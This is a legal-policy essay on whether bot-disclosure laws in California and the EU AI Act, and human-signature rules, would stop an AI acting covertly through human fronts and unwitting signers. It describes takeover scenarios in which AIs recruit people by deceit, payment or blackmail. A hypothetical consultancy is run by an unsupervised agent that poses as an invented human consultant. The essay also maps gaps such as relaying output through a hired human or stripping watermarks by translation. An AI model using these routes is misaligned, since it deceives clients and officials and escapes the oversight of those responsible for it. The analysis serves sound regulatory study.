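# Bot-disclosure laws and human-signature requirements as barriers to an AI acting covertly through people

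## What would covert AI authority be, and which laws stand in its way?

Bot-disclosure laws require whoever runs a chatbot or similar AI system to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Human-signature requirements make an act valid, or acceptable to the office that receives it, only if a human signs it or takes responsibility for it. California passed a disclosure law in 2018, and the European Union's AI Act has imposed broader duties since August 2026. Signature requirements are much older and are spread across company law, contract law, and the procedures of courts and public agencies.

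*Covert AI authority* is a situation in which an AI makes the important decisions while others believe that a human makes them. Legislators wrote bot-disclosure laws and human-signature requirements to address ordinary abuses, such as fraud, fake accounts and documents that nobody takes responsibility for. The same rules also bear on the risk that a capable AI might exercise covert authority through people.

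A case has to meet both halves of that definition. Suppose an insurer gives its chatbot a woman's name and a chatty manner, and customers take it for a person. That is deception, and perhaps illegal, but it isn't covert AI authority, because managers still set the premiums and decide which claims to pay. Under covert AI authority, an AI makes the decisions while people appear to make them, so a law aimed at the insurer's kind of deception may miss it.

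"The decisions that count" is the harder half to pin down. A director who reads an AI's draft contract, strikes out two clauses and signs it has made a decision about the contract, but one who signs two hundred unread drafts a day has not. Most real cases will probably fall between these two, and the signed page looks the same in all of them.

### The people in between

A *proxy* is any person through whom an AI acts, whether or not that person knows it. Sometimes the AI uses only the person's name. For example, it might sign a letter with the name and address of a retired teacher who never saw it. She might find out only if a reply arrives.

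An *unwitting signer* takes part without knowing that an AI is behind the request. For example, a bookkeeper might sign a form because of an email that seems to come from the boss but that an AI wrote on its own initiative.

A *front* knowingly lends a name, a signature or a physical presence to hide the real decision-maker, but need not know that the decision-maker is an AI. For example, a man who is paid a monthly fee to serve as a company's director for a client he has never met knows that he is hiding someone, so he is a front even if he thinks the client is a tax dodger.

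What the proxy knows affects what a warning is worth. A notice that the other party is an AI might stop an unwitting signer. It does nothing for the retired teacher, who never sees the conversation, and a front has already agreed to the concealment. (How easily an AI could find willing fronts is a separate matter, and an empirical one.)

Neither disclosure rules nor signature rules forbid a person from openly following an AI's advice. A shopkeeper might let a chatbot set every price in the shop and tell anyone who asks. This may be foolish, and the chatbot may have total influence over the shop, but nobody is deceived and the shopkeeper is still responsible for the prices.

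A small difference can separate this from covert authority. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder hands the market research, product prototype and investor pitch to a team of AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own. After the founder's initial instructions, the agents work with no human oversight. The founder can tell investors this, but if they suppose that the founder made the forecasts, the same company has moved some way towards covert AI authority.

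### Why an AI would work through people

Writers on AI risk expect a capable AI with its own aims to act through people because it has no legal standing, body or bank account. Some of these limits are easier to overcome than others.

Legal standing is the firmest barrier. The law lets two kinds of person own property, owe debts, make contracts and go to court: *natural persons*, who are human beings, and *legal persons*, which are entities such as companies. The list of persons in California's bot law is typical. It runs from natural persons through corporations, partnerships, estates and trusts to governments and "other legal entity", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 410* (2025), a bill to widen that law. The list is broad, but it does not include software acting for itself.

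The word "agent" is confusing here because in law it means a person with authority to act for another person, the *principal*. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard American definition from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the case law, under which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent usually keeps some discretion. In their example, an employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. Whether the assistant had authority to make that choice depends on what the assistant could reasonably believe the employer wanted.

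An AI agent may do the same errand as a human agent, but it is not a *legal agent*. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a program can be neither agent nor principal. Desai and Riedl think the law should not treat AI agents as legal agents. They call them "fundamentally software" and would control them by engineering rather than through the incentives and penalties that discipline human agents. They also describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could have a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

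The law ordinarily deals with software by looking for the person or company that was using it. This works well when the user is a company such as an airline, but with covert AI authority the nearest person is the front through whom the AI is acting.

In law, an *undisclosed principal* is someone who acts through an agent without the other side knowing they exist, as when a buyer sends a friend to bid for a house under the friend's own name. An AI acting covertly through a human front looks much like one. But a principal has to be a person, so the concept does not fit without being stretched.

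Money is a weaker obstacle. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) reports the complaint that being unable to transact and hold currency is a "huge limiting factor" for AI agents, then cites efforts to remove the limit. Coinbase offers blockchain tools, and established payment firms including Visa, Stripe and Mastercard are building services for agents. An agent that shops for a consumer still spends from the consumer's account, but a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, and the holder of the key need not have a name. An AI can therefore already pay people, though it cannot easily own a building or appear before a clerk.

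The best-known source for the wider argument is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers", which include hacking, long-range planning, psychological manipulation and the ability to quickly generate great wealth, controlled by the AI or its human allies. The allies can hold money and act in the world, abilities the machine lacks.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes about AI risk, considers AIs that are about as capable as people rather than superhuman. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Because humans can switch off the servers, the AIs in his scenario need property that nobody will think to shut down. They get it by recruiting people through deception, threats or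 sincere promises of good treatment later. The AIs give these recruits valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the recruits rent servers and buy premises. Karnofsky expects the authorities to have trouble detecting the danger because the site "would officially be human property".

This is the most extreme form of covert AI authority. The recruits are fronts, and Karnofsky also allows for unwitting helpers, such as people who build robots without knowing about a hidden means of control. In this piece he assumes, rather than argues, that AIs would have a hostile motive. He then asks what would happen next and calls the details speculative.

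Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect AIs to begin by getting individuals to act for them, by paying them or blackmailing them with stolen secrets, and to gain control of infrastructure and robots later. As evidence they cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, which asked its audience for funds to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that people will give money to a machine that asks, but the account's name advertised that it was a machine, so it is an example of open influence and is weak evidence of how an AI would fare while hiding.

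Critics have questioned the larger argument that a superintelligent AI could overpower humanity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that gave humans dominion over other animals, but Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. A review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, says that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves several questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

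I think the smaller claim holds despite these objections. Even someone who doubts that an AI will ever overthrow anything can accept that software needs a human to supply a lease, a directorship or a sworn statement, because of how the law defines a person. How much this would slow an AI down is a separate question, and the writers above mostly assume the answer.

### What the rules are for

A *disclosure duty* is a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI or with AI-made content. When California legislated in 2018, the main concern was bots that posed as humans to induce purchases or influence elections, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The committee, writing in 2025, adds that "even five years ago" it would have seemed absurd to think a chatbot could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Legislators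 in 2018 were thinking of deceptive accounts and the people who ran them, not of an AI with its own plans.

The EU's reason is a little broader. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people who know they are talking to an AI can make informed decisions and judge how far to trust it. The duties fall on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Either can be an individual, a company or other legal person, or a public body. Like California's law, the Act applies to a person or organization that is responsible for the AI and can be fined.

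A *human-signatory requirement* is a legal rule that an act is valid, or will be accepted, only if a human being signs it or answers for it. Its purpose is to establish who is responsible. *Introduction to the law of electronic signatures*, a presentation by Castellani from the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL), lists three basic functions of a handwritten signature: it identifies a person, connects that person with the content of a document, and shows an intention to be bound. UNCITRAL calls its Model Law on Electronic Commerce the most widely used set of criteria for electronic equivalents. The Model Law keeps the same core functions, requiring that the method identify the person and indicate "that person's approval" of the information.

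Signature requirements ask only that a person approve a document. Ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote, and chief executives sign accounts that they could not have compiled. The signature gives a court or a creditor someone to pursue, and no one expects it to prove whose idea the document was. A person acting as a front for an AI can fully meet this requirement, since the front is real, identifiable and intends to sign. So neither signature requirements nor bot-disclosure laws come from a concern with a *scheming* AI, one that hides its aims from the people around it while it pursues them. If the rules hinder such an AI, they do so as a side effect.

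### A consultancy with nobody in it

Suppose an AI agent runs a small firm that advises food producers in California and Europe on labelling rules. The founder told it to grow the business and no longer reads its messages. The firm's website shows the face and plausible career of a consultant who does not exist. The agent may have no sinister aim. Perhaps it poses as a human because clients bought more when they thought a human was advising them. It can write, talk on the phone and pay bills, and it has four jobs to do.

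(a) The AI sells its services online. It needs no proxy for this, because it can chat with producers and email them itself. Disclosure duties are the obvious obstacle, but it is hard to say whom they bind. The AI company that built the underlying system is a provider. The deployer should be the founder, who is no longer involved.

(b) It forms a company and signs contracts, say with a laboratory that tests food samples. The company may have to name a director and a *beneficial owner*, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names are on its papers. The invented consultant will fail an identity check, but the agent could pay someone to act as a front or hire a freelancer who believes the real owner is a busy man abroad.

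(c) It files the company's own applications with a public agency, along with a comment on a proposed labelling rule that would bring in a lot of business. It could submit the comment under a real producer's name without asking. It could also persuade a dozen clients to send in comments that it drafted. Those clients would be unwitting signers even if they agreed with every word.

(d) It tries to shape the agency's decision on that rule. It cannot sign anything here, because the decision belongs to an official. If it sends her a briefing under the consultant's name, and she reads it, checks the figures and is convinced, she has been deceived about the author, but the decision is still hers. If she openly asks an AI for advice, she is in the shopkeeper's position. But if she pastes the agent's draft into the final rule unread, while the public assumes she weighed the arguments, an AI has made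 an official decision under a valid human signature.

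## What does California's bot law forbid?

California's bot law, which the Legislature passed as SB 1001 in 2018, took effect on July 1, 2019. The ban is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. It applies when a person uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California and intends to mislead them about its artificial identity. The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to prompt a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. A person who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

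SB 1001 contains no general rule that bots must identify themselves, though people often summarize it that way. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) recount that the state Senate approved a broader bill against using bots to mislead people, and that the Assembly then narrowed it to commerce and elections.

### The conditions in turn

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". It is unsettled how much human involvement takes an account outside that definition. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), a note by the litigator Richard Schwartz for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, describes a customer-service account that asks a few standard questions and then hands over to an employee. That account might not count as a bot,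 even though software handles much of the conversation.

The code's definition of "person" also includes companies, so a company could argue that its automated posts are the result of a person, namely itself. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law with little effect.

"Online" means on a public-facing website or app. That includes a chat window on a shop's site but seems to exclude ordinary phone calls, and so a system like Google's Duplex. Lamo and Calo describe Duplex, released in 2018, as software that books appointments by telephone and imitates human pauses and "ums". Email is harder to classify because the service is open to the public but the messages are private.

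The ban requires deceit about both the speaker and the message. Suppose a bicycle shop's bot calls itself Dana and describes a bicycle accurately. The bot has misled the customer about what it is, but the content is true, so on a literal reading the shop has not broken the law. If the bot adds "I ride this model to work", the content is false too. It is unclear how strictly a court would separate the two kinds of deceit.

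Lawyers who advise companies tend to read the law broadly. According to Daily Journal's *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, the usual interpretation of the sales provision covers any bot that does customer service. Labeling all such bots is sensible for a client who wants to stay out of trouble, since a label is easy to add, but the law still requires proof of deceit.

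The label must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. According to the ABTL note, the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would probably be enough. The label need not identify the bot's operator or reveal whether a human or the software makes the business decisions. An AI could therefore run a company behind a correctly labelled chat window while customers assumed a human manager was in charge.

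### The figure of 10 million

Some summaries wrongly limit the ban to large platforms. The ABTL note, for instance, says the law covers only bots on social media platforms with 10 million or more users, and concludes that bots on retail websites can ignore it. That number appears in the code only in the definition of "online platform", a site or app with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States for most of the past year. The ban instead uses the term "online", which has no minimum size.

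The term "online platform" appears again only in the California Legislature's *California § 17942* (2018), which exempts the platforms' service providers, such as web hosts, from any duty. The size threshold in the term's definition therefore applies only to that exemption and does not protect a bot on a small consultancy's website. The definition is probably left over from an earlier draft, which would have required large platforms to investigate users' reports of deceptive bots and pass information to the state's Attorney General (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2018). The Legislature dropped those duties but kept the definition.

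### Who is bound, and what falls outside

The law places the duty on the person using the bot, so the bot itself cannot break it. The intent to mislead must also be a person's, which makes the law hard to apply when an AI decided by itself to pose as a human.

Much of what a covert AI would want from people has nothing to do with shopping or elections. A bot that poses as a colleague and asks for a copy of a building's floor plan is after a favour. One that befriends a lonely man and talks him round to a cause over several months is also outside the ban, unless it is after his vote. So is lobbying, because a legislator's vote on a bill is not "a vote in an election", and neither is an agency's decision on a rule. (California took up AI and public agencies separately, in SB 1159.)

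It is less clear whether the ban covers job offers. A bot that hires a freelancer is prompting someone to sell a service, which on a literal reading meets the ban's last condition. An ordinary employment contract fits the words "commercial transaction" less well. Even with a freelancer, the ban applies only if the bot also deceives the person about the content of its message. If the bot describes the work and the pay truthfully and lies only about being human, the offer is probably lawful under SB 1001. This gap may matter more than the others, since an AI would get its proxies by hiring them.

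### A ban without a penalty

The code sets no fine for breaking the ban and names nobody to enforce it. According to the ABTL note, a court would probably not let a deceived customer sue. The note relies on *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), in which the California Supreme Court looked for evidence that legislators had meant to let private people sue under a labour law, and found none. The only hint about enforcement in the history of SB 1001 is a committee's estimate that the state Department of Justice would spend tens of thousands of dollars investigating and prosecuting violations, which the note calculates is less than the cost of one full-time lawyer for a year.

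The Attorney General could enforce the bot law through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice, and seek up to $2,500 per violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A deceived customer could also sue for fraud. The facts that violate the bot law would nearly establish fraud, so the customer would mainly have to show that they also reasonably relied on the lie. These laws help voters less, because a bot operator who sways an election may not be running a business, and a voter who changed their mind has no obvious financial loss to show.

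Web searches turn up no enforcement action or judgment under SB 1001 since July 2019. Companies may be complying, or lawyers may find other laws easier to use. One lawsuit gives some support to the second explanation. In January 2025 Eliza Taylor sued ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes phone orders for restaurants, over a call she had made to Domino's. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that she sued under the state's wiretapping law and that a federal judge let the case proceed in August. She alleged that the company had intercepted and recorded the call. Under the bot law, she would have had to show that someone intended to deceive her.

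### The bill that would have made it a real disclosure law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), proposed by Assembly Member Wilson, would have replaced most of this, dropping both intent requirements and the restriction to sales and votes. Anyone using a bot to communicate "autonomously" would have had to make sure that it disclosed what it was in its first message, answered truthfully when asked (some bots deny being bots in tests), and did not try to mislead people about it. Public prosecutors could have sought court orders and $1,000 per violation.

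The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the word "autonomously" exempted bots with some form of human oversight, following an earlier law that lets a clinic send AI-written messages without a disclaimer if a licensed professional has read them first. The exemption is reasonable for clinics, but it would also have given an operator who disliked the label a reason to hire someone to press "send", and the bill didn't specify how carefully that person had to read the messages.

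The committee expected "bad actors" to ignore the rule, but it also expected people to become more watchful as honest companies complied.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, Microsoft supported it, and the committee had received no timely opposition by its July hearing. The last recorded action came on August 29, 2025, when the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill under submission instead of sending it to the full Senate.

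### Companion chatbots

The Legislature did pass disclosure rules for a narrower class of product, companion chatbots, in SB 243, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes these as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used solely for customer service or business operations. Unlike SB 1001, it gives users a right to sue (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, 2025).

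Another California law, SB 1119, followed on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it limits the time minors can spend with chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. These provisions protect children but don't help an adult who mistakes a business's bot for a human.

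Twelve states, including California, now have companion-bot laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require providers to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI, and that all except Hawaii's exempt business bots. Nine of the laws don't take effect until 2027. Five states define the product broadly, as any bot that simulates human conversation, but still exempt business bots.

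| Law | What triggers disclosure | Business bots |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 (California, 2018) | No general duty; disclosure protects someone who would otherwise be liable for deceit aimed at a sale or vote | Covered |
| AB 410 (California, never enacted) | The first message from an autonomous bot that a reasonable person could take for human | Covered |
| SB 243 (California, 2025) | A reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human; for a known minor, always, with a reminder every three hours | Excluded |
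| New York (2025) | Use of an AI companion, with reminders at set intervals | Excluded |
| Washington (from 2027) | Use of a companion bot; the provider must also stop it from claiming to be human to any user | Excluded |

Maine's Chatbot Disclosure Act of June 2025 instead puts the duty to disclose on businesses that use AI chatbots, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). It is closer to the consultancy's situation than any of the companion laws.

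### The free-speech objection

The best-known American objection to requiring every bot to identify itself comes from Lamo and Calo. They accept that the state may regulate bots, but argue that a disclosure rule forces the human or company behind a bot to make a statement they would rather not make. Courts call this compelled speech and want a good reason for it. In commerce, courts already allow factual disclosures reasonably related to preventing consumer deception. Protecting elections can be a reason too. But no single reason covers all bots, and for some it is hard to think of any. Lamo and Calo mention @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts ideas for strange stories, where not knowing whether a human is behind it can be part of the work.

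Lamo and Calo also have a more practical worry about enforcement. Suppose an anonymous account keeps attacking a local politician before an election, and the politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor. The only way to check is to find whoever runs the account, so a real critic would have to give up anonymity to prove they were human. Lamo and Calo add that future bots might respond to such accusations by calling on a person kept in reserve for the purpose. The disclosure law would then have created a need for a front, in the sense used here.

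They also doubt that labels address the main harm, which comes from the number of bots. A thousand labelled bots can still inflate a politician's following or push a topic up the trending list.

One reply is to keep the law narrow, as California did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* defends SB 1001 as a possible template for that reason, and Lamo and Calo themselves suggest starting with commercial bots. Calo was still uneasy about the enacted law. In Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*, he wonders how anyone can tell when a bot's unpredictable text proposes a sale or influences an election, and whether operators will hold back for fear of guessing wrong. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, proposes widening the commercial part of the law and not singling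 out political content.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Assembly that AB 410's across-the-board duty to disclose bots violated the First Amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that older chatbots recited lines a programmer had written, so restricting them restricted the programmer's speech, but that nobody writes the lines of a system built by machine learning. The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that such technology may weaken the connection between a system's output and any human's right to speak. It added that the bill let bots discuss anything as long as they disclosed that they were bots, and that courts usually uphold disclosure rules. It conceded that someone might tune a bot so closely to their own views that its speech was really theirs.

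If the committee is right, the free-speech objection is weakest for bots that act without human direction, the kind that could exercise covert AI authority. SB 1001 is also weakest against these bots, because it requires a human or company that meant to deceive, and such a party is harder to find when the bot gets less direction.

### The consultancy's chat window

In the food-labelling example, the AI chats with a cheese maker in Fresno through the consultancy's website. It gives the invented consultant's name, claims a long career advising dairies, and sells the cheese maker a review of its labels.

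Most of the law's conditions are met. The account is automated, the site is public, the buyer is in California and the AI wants a sale. The career is a lie about content as well as identity, so even the strict reading is satisfied. The missing condition is intent. If the founder, who no longer reads the AI's messages, has never heard of the consultant, it is hard to see how they intended to mislead anyone. The firm is a legal person, but its intent would ordinarily have to come from some human in it. Another California law, AB 316, bars a business that used an AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That probably doesn't supply the intent that a prosecutor has to prove under SB 1001. The situation changes if a customer complains and the founder leaves the consultant's face on the site, because a human then knows about the deception.

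AB 410 would have avoided the problem because it required no intent. The founder or the firm would have owed $1,000 for each violation. The simplest way to comply would have been to put a disclosure at the top of the chat window, and the AI could then have kept running the firm.

The AI could instead hire a freelancer to write to the cheese maker. She uses her own name and pastes in advice that arrives each morning from an employer she has never met. The cheese maker is then corresponding with a human, and the account is no longer automated. A prosecutor might argue that the words are "not the result of a person", but she chooses to send each message, and the phrase is vague enough to protect her. AB 410 would probably not have covered her either, because she supervises what goes out. If she claims experience that she doesn't have, she may be committing fraud. If she makes no false claims,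 nobody has lied to the cheese maker, yet an AI still decides what he should print on his labels. The arrangement costs the AI her wages, and she can speak to him by phone if he asks whether he is dealing with a bot.

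## What do the EU AI Act's transparency duties require, and of whom?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Unlike California's bot law, it covers more than sales and votes and requires no proof of intent to deceive. It also puts much of the burden on the company that builds an AI system, while California's law puts it on the person using the bot.

Three of its duties bear on an AI that acts through people. Under Article 50(1), providers must design systems that converse with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Under 50(2), providers must mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Under 50(4), deployers must label deepfakes and some published text. (A fourth duty, in 50(3), concerns systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric data.)

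The Act's wording is brief, so its interpretation depends heavily on the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's analysis of the May draft (Conventus Law, 2026), national authorities will probably still follow the guidelines closely. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, already explains Article 50(1) using the Commission's four conditions.

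### Four conditions for a notice

The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI arises only if all four hold:

1. The system must be an AI system. An out-of-office reply or a bot that matches fixed questions to fixed answers doesn't count.
2. The provider must intend it to interact, meaning that both sides can send something and respond to what they receive. One question and one reply are enough, and the AI may be the one to start. Email and phone calls both count, which is clearer than the position in California.
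3. The interaction must be direct.
4. The other party must be a natural person. Someone acting for a company still qualifies, but traffic between machines that no human is meant to see does not.

For an AI that works through people, the most important condition in Article 50(1) is that the AI interacts directly with the person. The European Commission explains this as communicating with the person "rather than through a human intermediary". If a customer-service worker uses an AI tool to help write her replies, the customer is dealing with her, and no notice is required. The same goes for AI text that another person passes on. An AI that hires someone to communicate with a customer on its behalf may therefore take the whole conversation outside Article 50(1).

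The Commission anticipated part of this by saying that the mere possibility of a human stepping in doesn't remove the duty. Where a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need a notice unless humans properly review them and send them as the customer's main correspondents. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, by two lawyers at the firm Stibbe, takes this to mean that having a human just copy and paste doesn't avoid the rule. The lawyers compare this with Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means and also can't be avoided by adding a token human. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because Article 22 concerns who drives a decision, while Article 50(1) concerns who is at the other end of a conversation.

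Neither of those two questions covers covert AI authority. Suppose the freelancer from the California example, who pastes an AI's advice into her emails, writes to a jam maker in Ghent. If she pastes the advice unread, the Stibbe lawyers would say the jam maker is owed a notice. If she reads each message, finds it sensible and sends it, no notice is due, even though the AI still picks the clients and decides what they should print on their jars.

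Article 50(1) places the disclosure duty on the provider, who cannot see what a user does with the text after it leaves the system. The user has no duty under the article, even if she pastes the text without reading it.

### Agents that contact strangers

The Act never uses the word "agent", but the guidelines do address agents. Bird & Bird report that the Commission considered adding the concept through the Digital Omnibus but decided against it. According to Cooley (2026), this package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

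Under paragraph 31 of the final text, an agent whose provider can't tell in advance whether it will interact with people must identify itself wherever such contact is "reasonably likely". Paragraph 28 of the May draft required this wherever contact was likely. The European Commission wants providers to build the disclosure into the agent's architecture as well as its instructions. The rule covers agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things, including chains of agents in which only the last one interacts with a human.

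The Stibbe lawyers point out that Article 50(1) covers systems *intended* to interact with people, while the Commission's guidelines cover agents *capable* of it. A provider facing a fine could argue that the Commission has read the Act too broadly, and a court would be free to agree.

William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that the final text also requires an agent to disclose the person it is acting for. This requirement is missing from both Bird & Bird's and Covington's (2026) summaries of the draft, so it may be new. The Commission suggests that agents could use electronic credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets to prove who they are and what they are authorized to do.

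This comes closer than anything in California's law to revealing who is behind a message. But the consultancy's agent could truthfully say that it acts for the consultancy, and the jam maker still wouldn't know who runs the firm. An agent pursuing its own aims would have no person to name. Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to whoever instructs them at key steps, such as when they seek authorization or report back. This helps only if someone is still reading the agent's messages, which the consultancy's founder no longer does.

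### When no notice is due

A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, in the words of the Act quoted by Pinsent Masons, that they are dealing with an AI. The provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target audience, and then what an average member of that group would notice.

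The European Commission says the exception should cover only cases where there is almost no doubt that the person is dealing with an AI, because people who know that chatbots exist don't necessarily recognize one when they meet it. The exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot open to the public. A human profile picture or a natural-sounding voice counts against the provider. The consultancy could not use the exception, because it presents its AI as an invented human consultant.

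Another exception covers systems that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime, and the Commission gives an AI undercover agent as one example. EU law therefore allows some AI systems to pose as human if a statute permits it and sets safeguards.

Where a notice is due, one prominent statement before the first exchange is usually enough, such as a label at the top of an email. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't suffice, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. Longer or riskier dealings, including legal and financial advice, probably need reminders. (Whether people act differently after reading such notices is a separate question.)

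None of these duties requires anyone to disclose who makes the decisions. Article 26(11) comes closer, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. When such a system makes or helps make decisions about people, its deployer must tell them that it is being used. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

### Marks that software can read

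Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-made content invisibly, for example with watermarks or metadata, and to provide a way to detect the marks. The grace period for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December 2026.

Unlike the notice, the mark doesn't depend on who delivers the text. If the freelancer pastes an AI's advice into her own email, a watermark in the wording may go with it. But the jam maker would have to suspect something and run a check, since the European Commission treats the time of exposure as the moment when a person chooses to verify the content. A positive result would show that an AI wrote the words but not whose AI it was, because the Commission says that marking concerns how content was made and that providers should not process information about its creator for this purpose.

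The marking duty has other gaps. It does not cover source code, very short texts or an agent's web requests, and marks must be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Covington listed machine translation among the changes that needed marking under the draft, but the final guidelines exempt it as a kind of editing. An AI could therefore write in one language and have a second system translate the result. The second system would not have to mark its output, and the first system's watermark might not survive the translation.

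The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, sets out ways to meet this duty and the labelling duty. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission says that it and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show compliance. Non-signatories must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. The code doesn't cover the notice required by Article 50(1), for which providers choose their own methods.

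### Labels that people can see

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes so that people can recognize them without any tool; an invisible mark is not enough. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes icons the Commission has proposed for these labels.

The Act's definition of a deepfake covers AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include someone who could plausibly exist, so an AI-generated photograph of a person who never existed can be a deepfake. The definition applies whether or not the deployer meant to mislead. If an AI made the consultant's face, the firm must label the image on its own website.

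Bird & Bird thought the draft's exception for purely personal use was narrow, because it would not have covered a deepfake of a local mayor shared to attack his policies. The final text exempts deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity is acting professionally. A paid helper who makes videos with an AI tool may therefore have to label them, while a volunteer persuaded to join the cause does not.

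The duty to label text is narrower. It applies only to text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which includes politics, public administration, health and consumer safety. It does not cover private correspondence or, to use one of the Commission's examples, a consultant's AI-written advice to a client on regulatory compliance. The consultancy sells almost exactly this kind of advice.

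The label can be left off if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for it.

*Review* means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and at least checks the facts. *Editorial control* means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text for substantive reasons and actually uses that power. Spell-checks, quick approvals and reviews by another AI don't count. If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

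*Editorial responsibility* means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The publisher should make contact details easy to find, but these can be for a company or a job title rather than a named human. A firm controlled by an AI could therefore meet this condition by naming itself.

Review is harder to fake in principle. An editor who checks every figure in an article, and would have rejected it if they were wrong, has exercised real judgement, so the Act lets the article appear without a label even if an AI chose the subject and the angle. An editor who signs articles without reading them doesn't meet the requirement, but readers can't tell from the page whether an article was reviewed. William Fry advises publishers to document their editorial workflows, which would give an inspector something to examine, though an AI could easily write these records too.

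### The consultancy's correspondence

Suppose the consultancy bought its agent ready-made from an AI company. The AI company is then the provider, and the consultancy is the deployer.

| What happens | Must anyone tell the reader? | On whom the duty falls | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI emails a customer | Yes, with a notice that it is an AI | The AI company, as provider | The exchange is two-way and direct |
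| The AI drafts the email and an employee sends it | No, if the employee properly reviews the draft | Nobody | A human is the customer's correspondent, and a private email isn't published text |
| The AI writes an article on allergen labels and an editor signs it | No, if the editor checks the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility; otherwise it needs a label | The consultancy, as deployer | The article informs the public about consumer safety |

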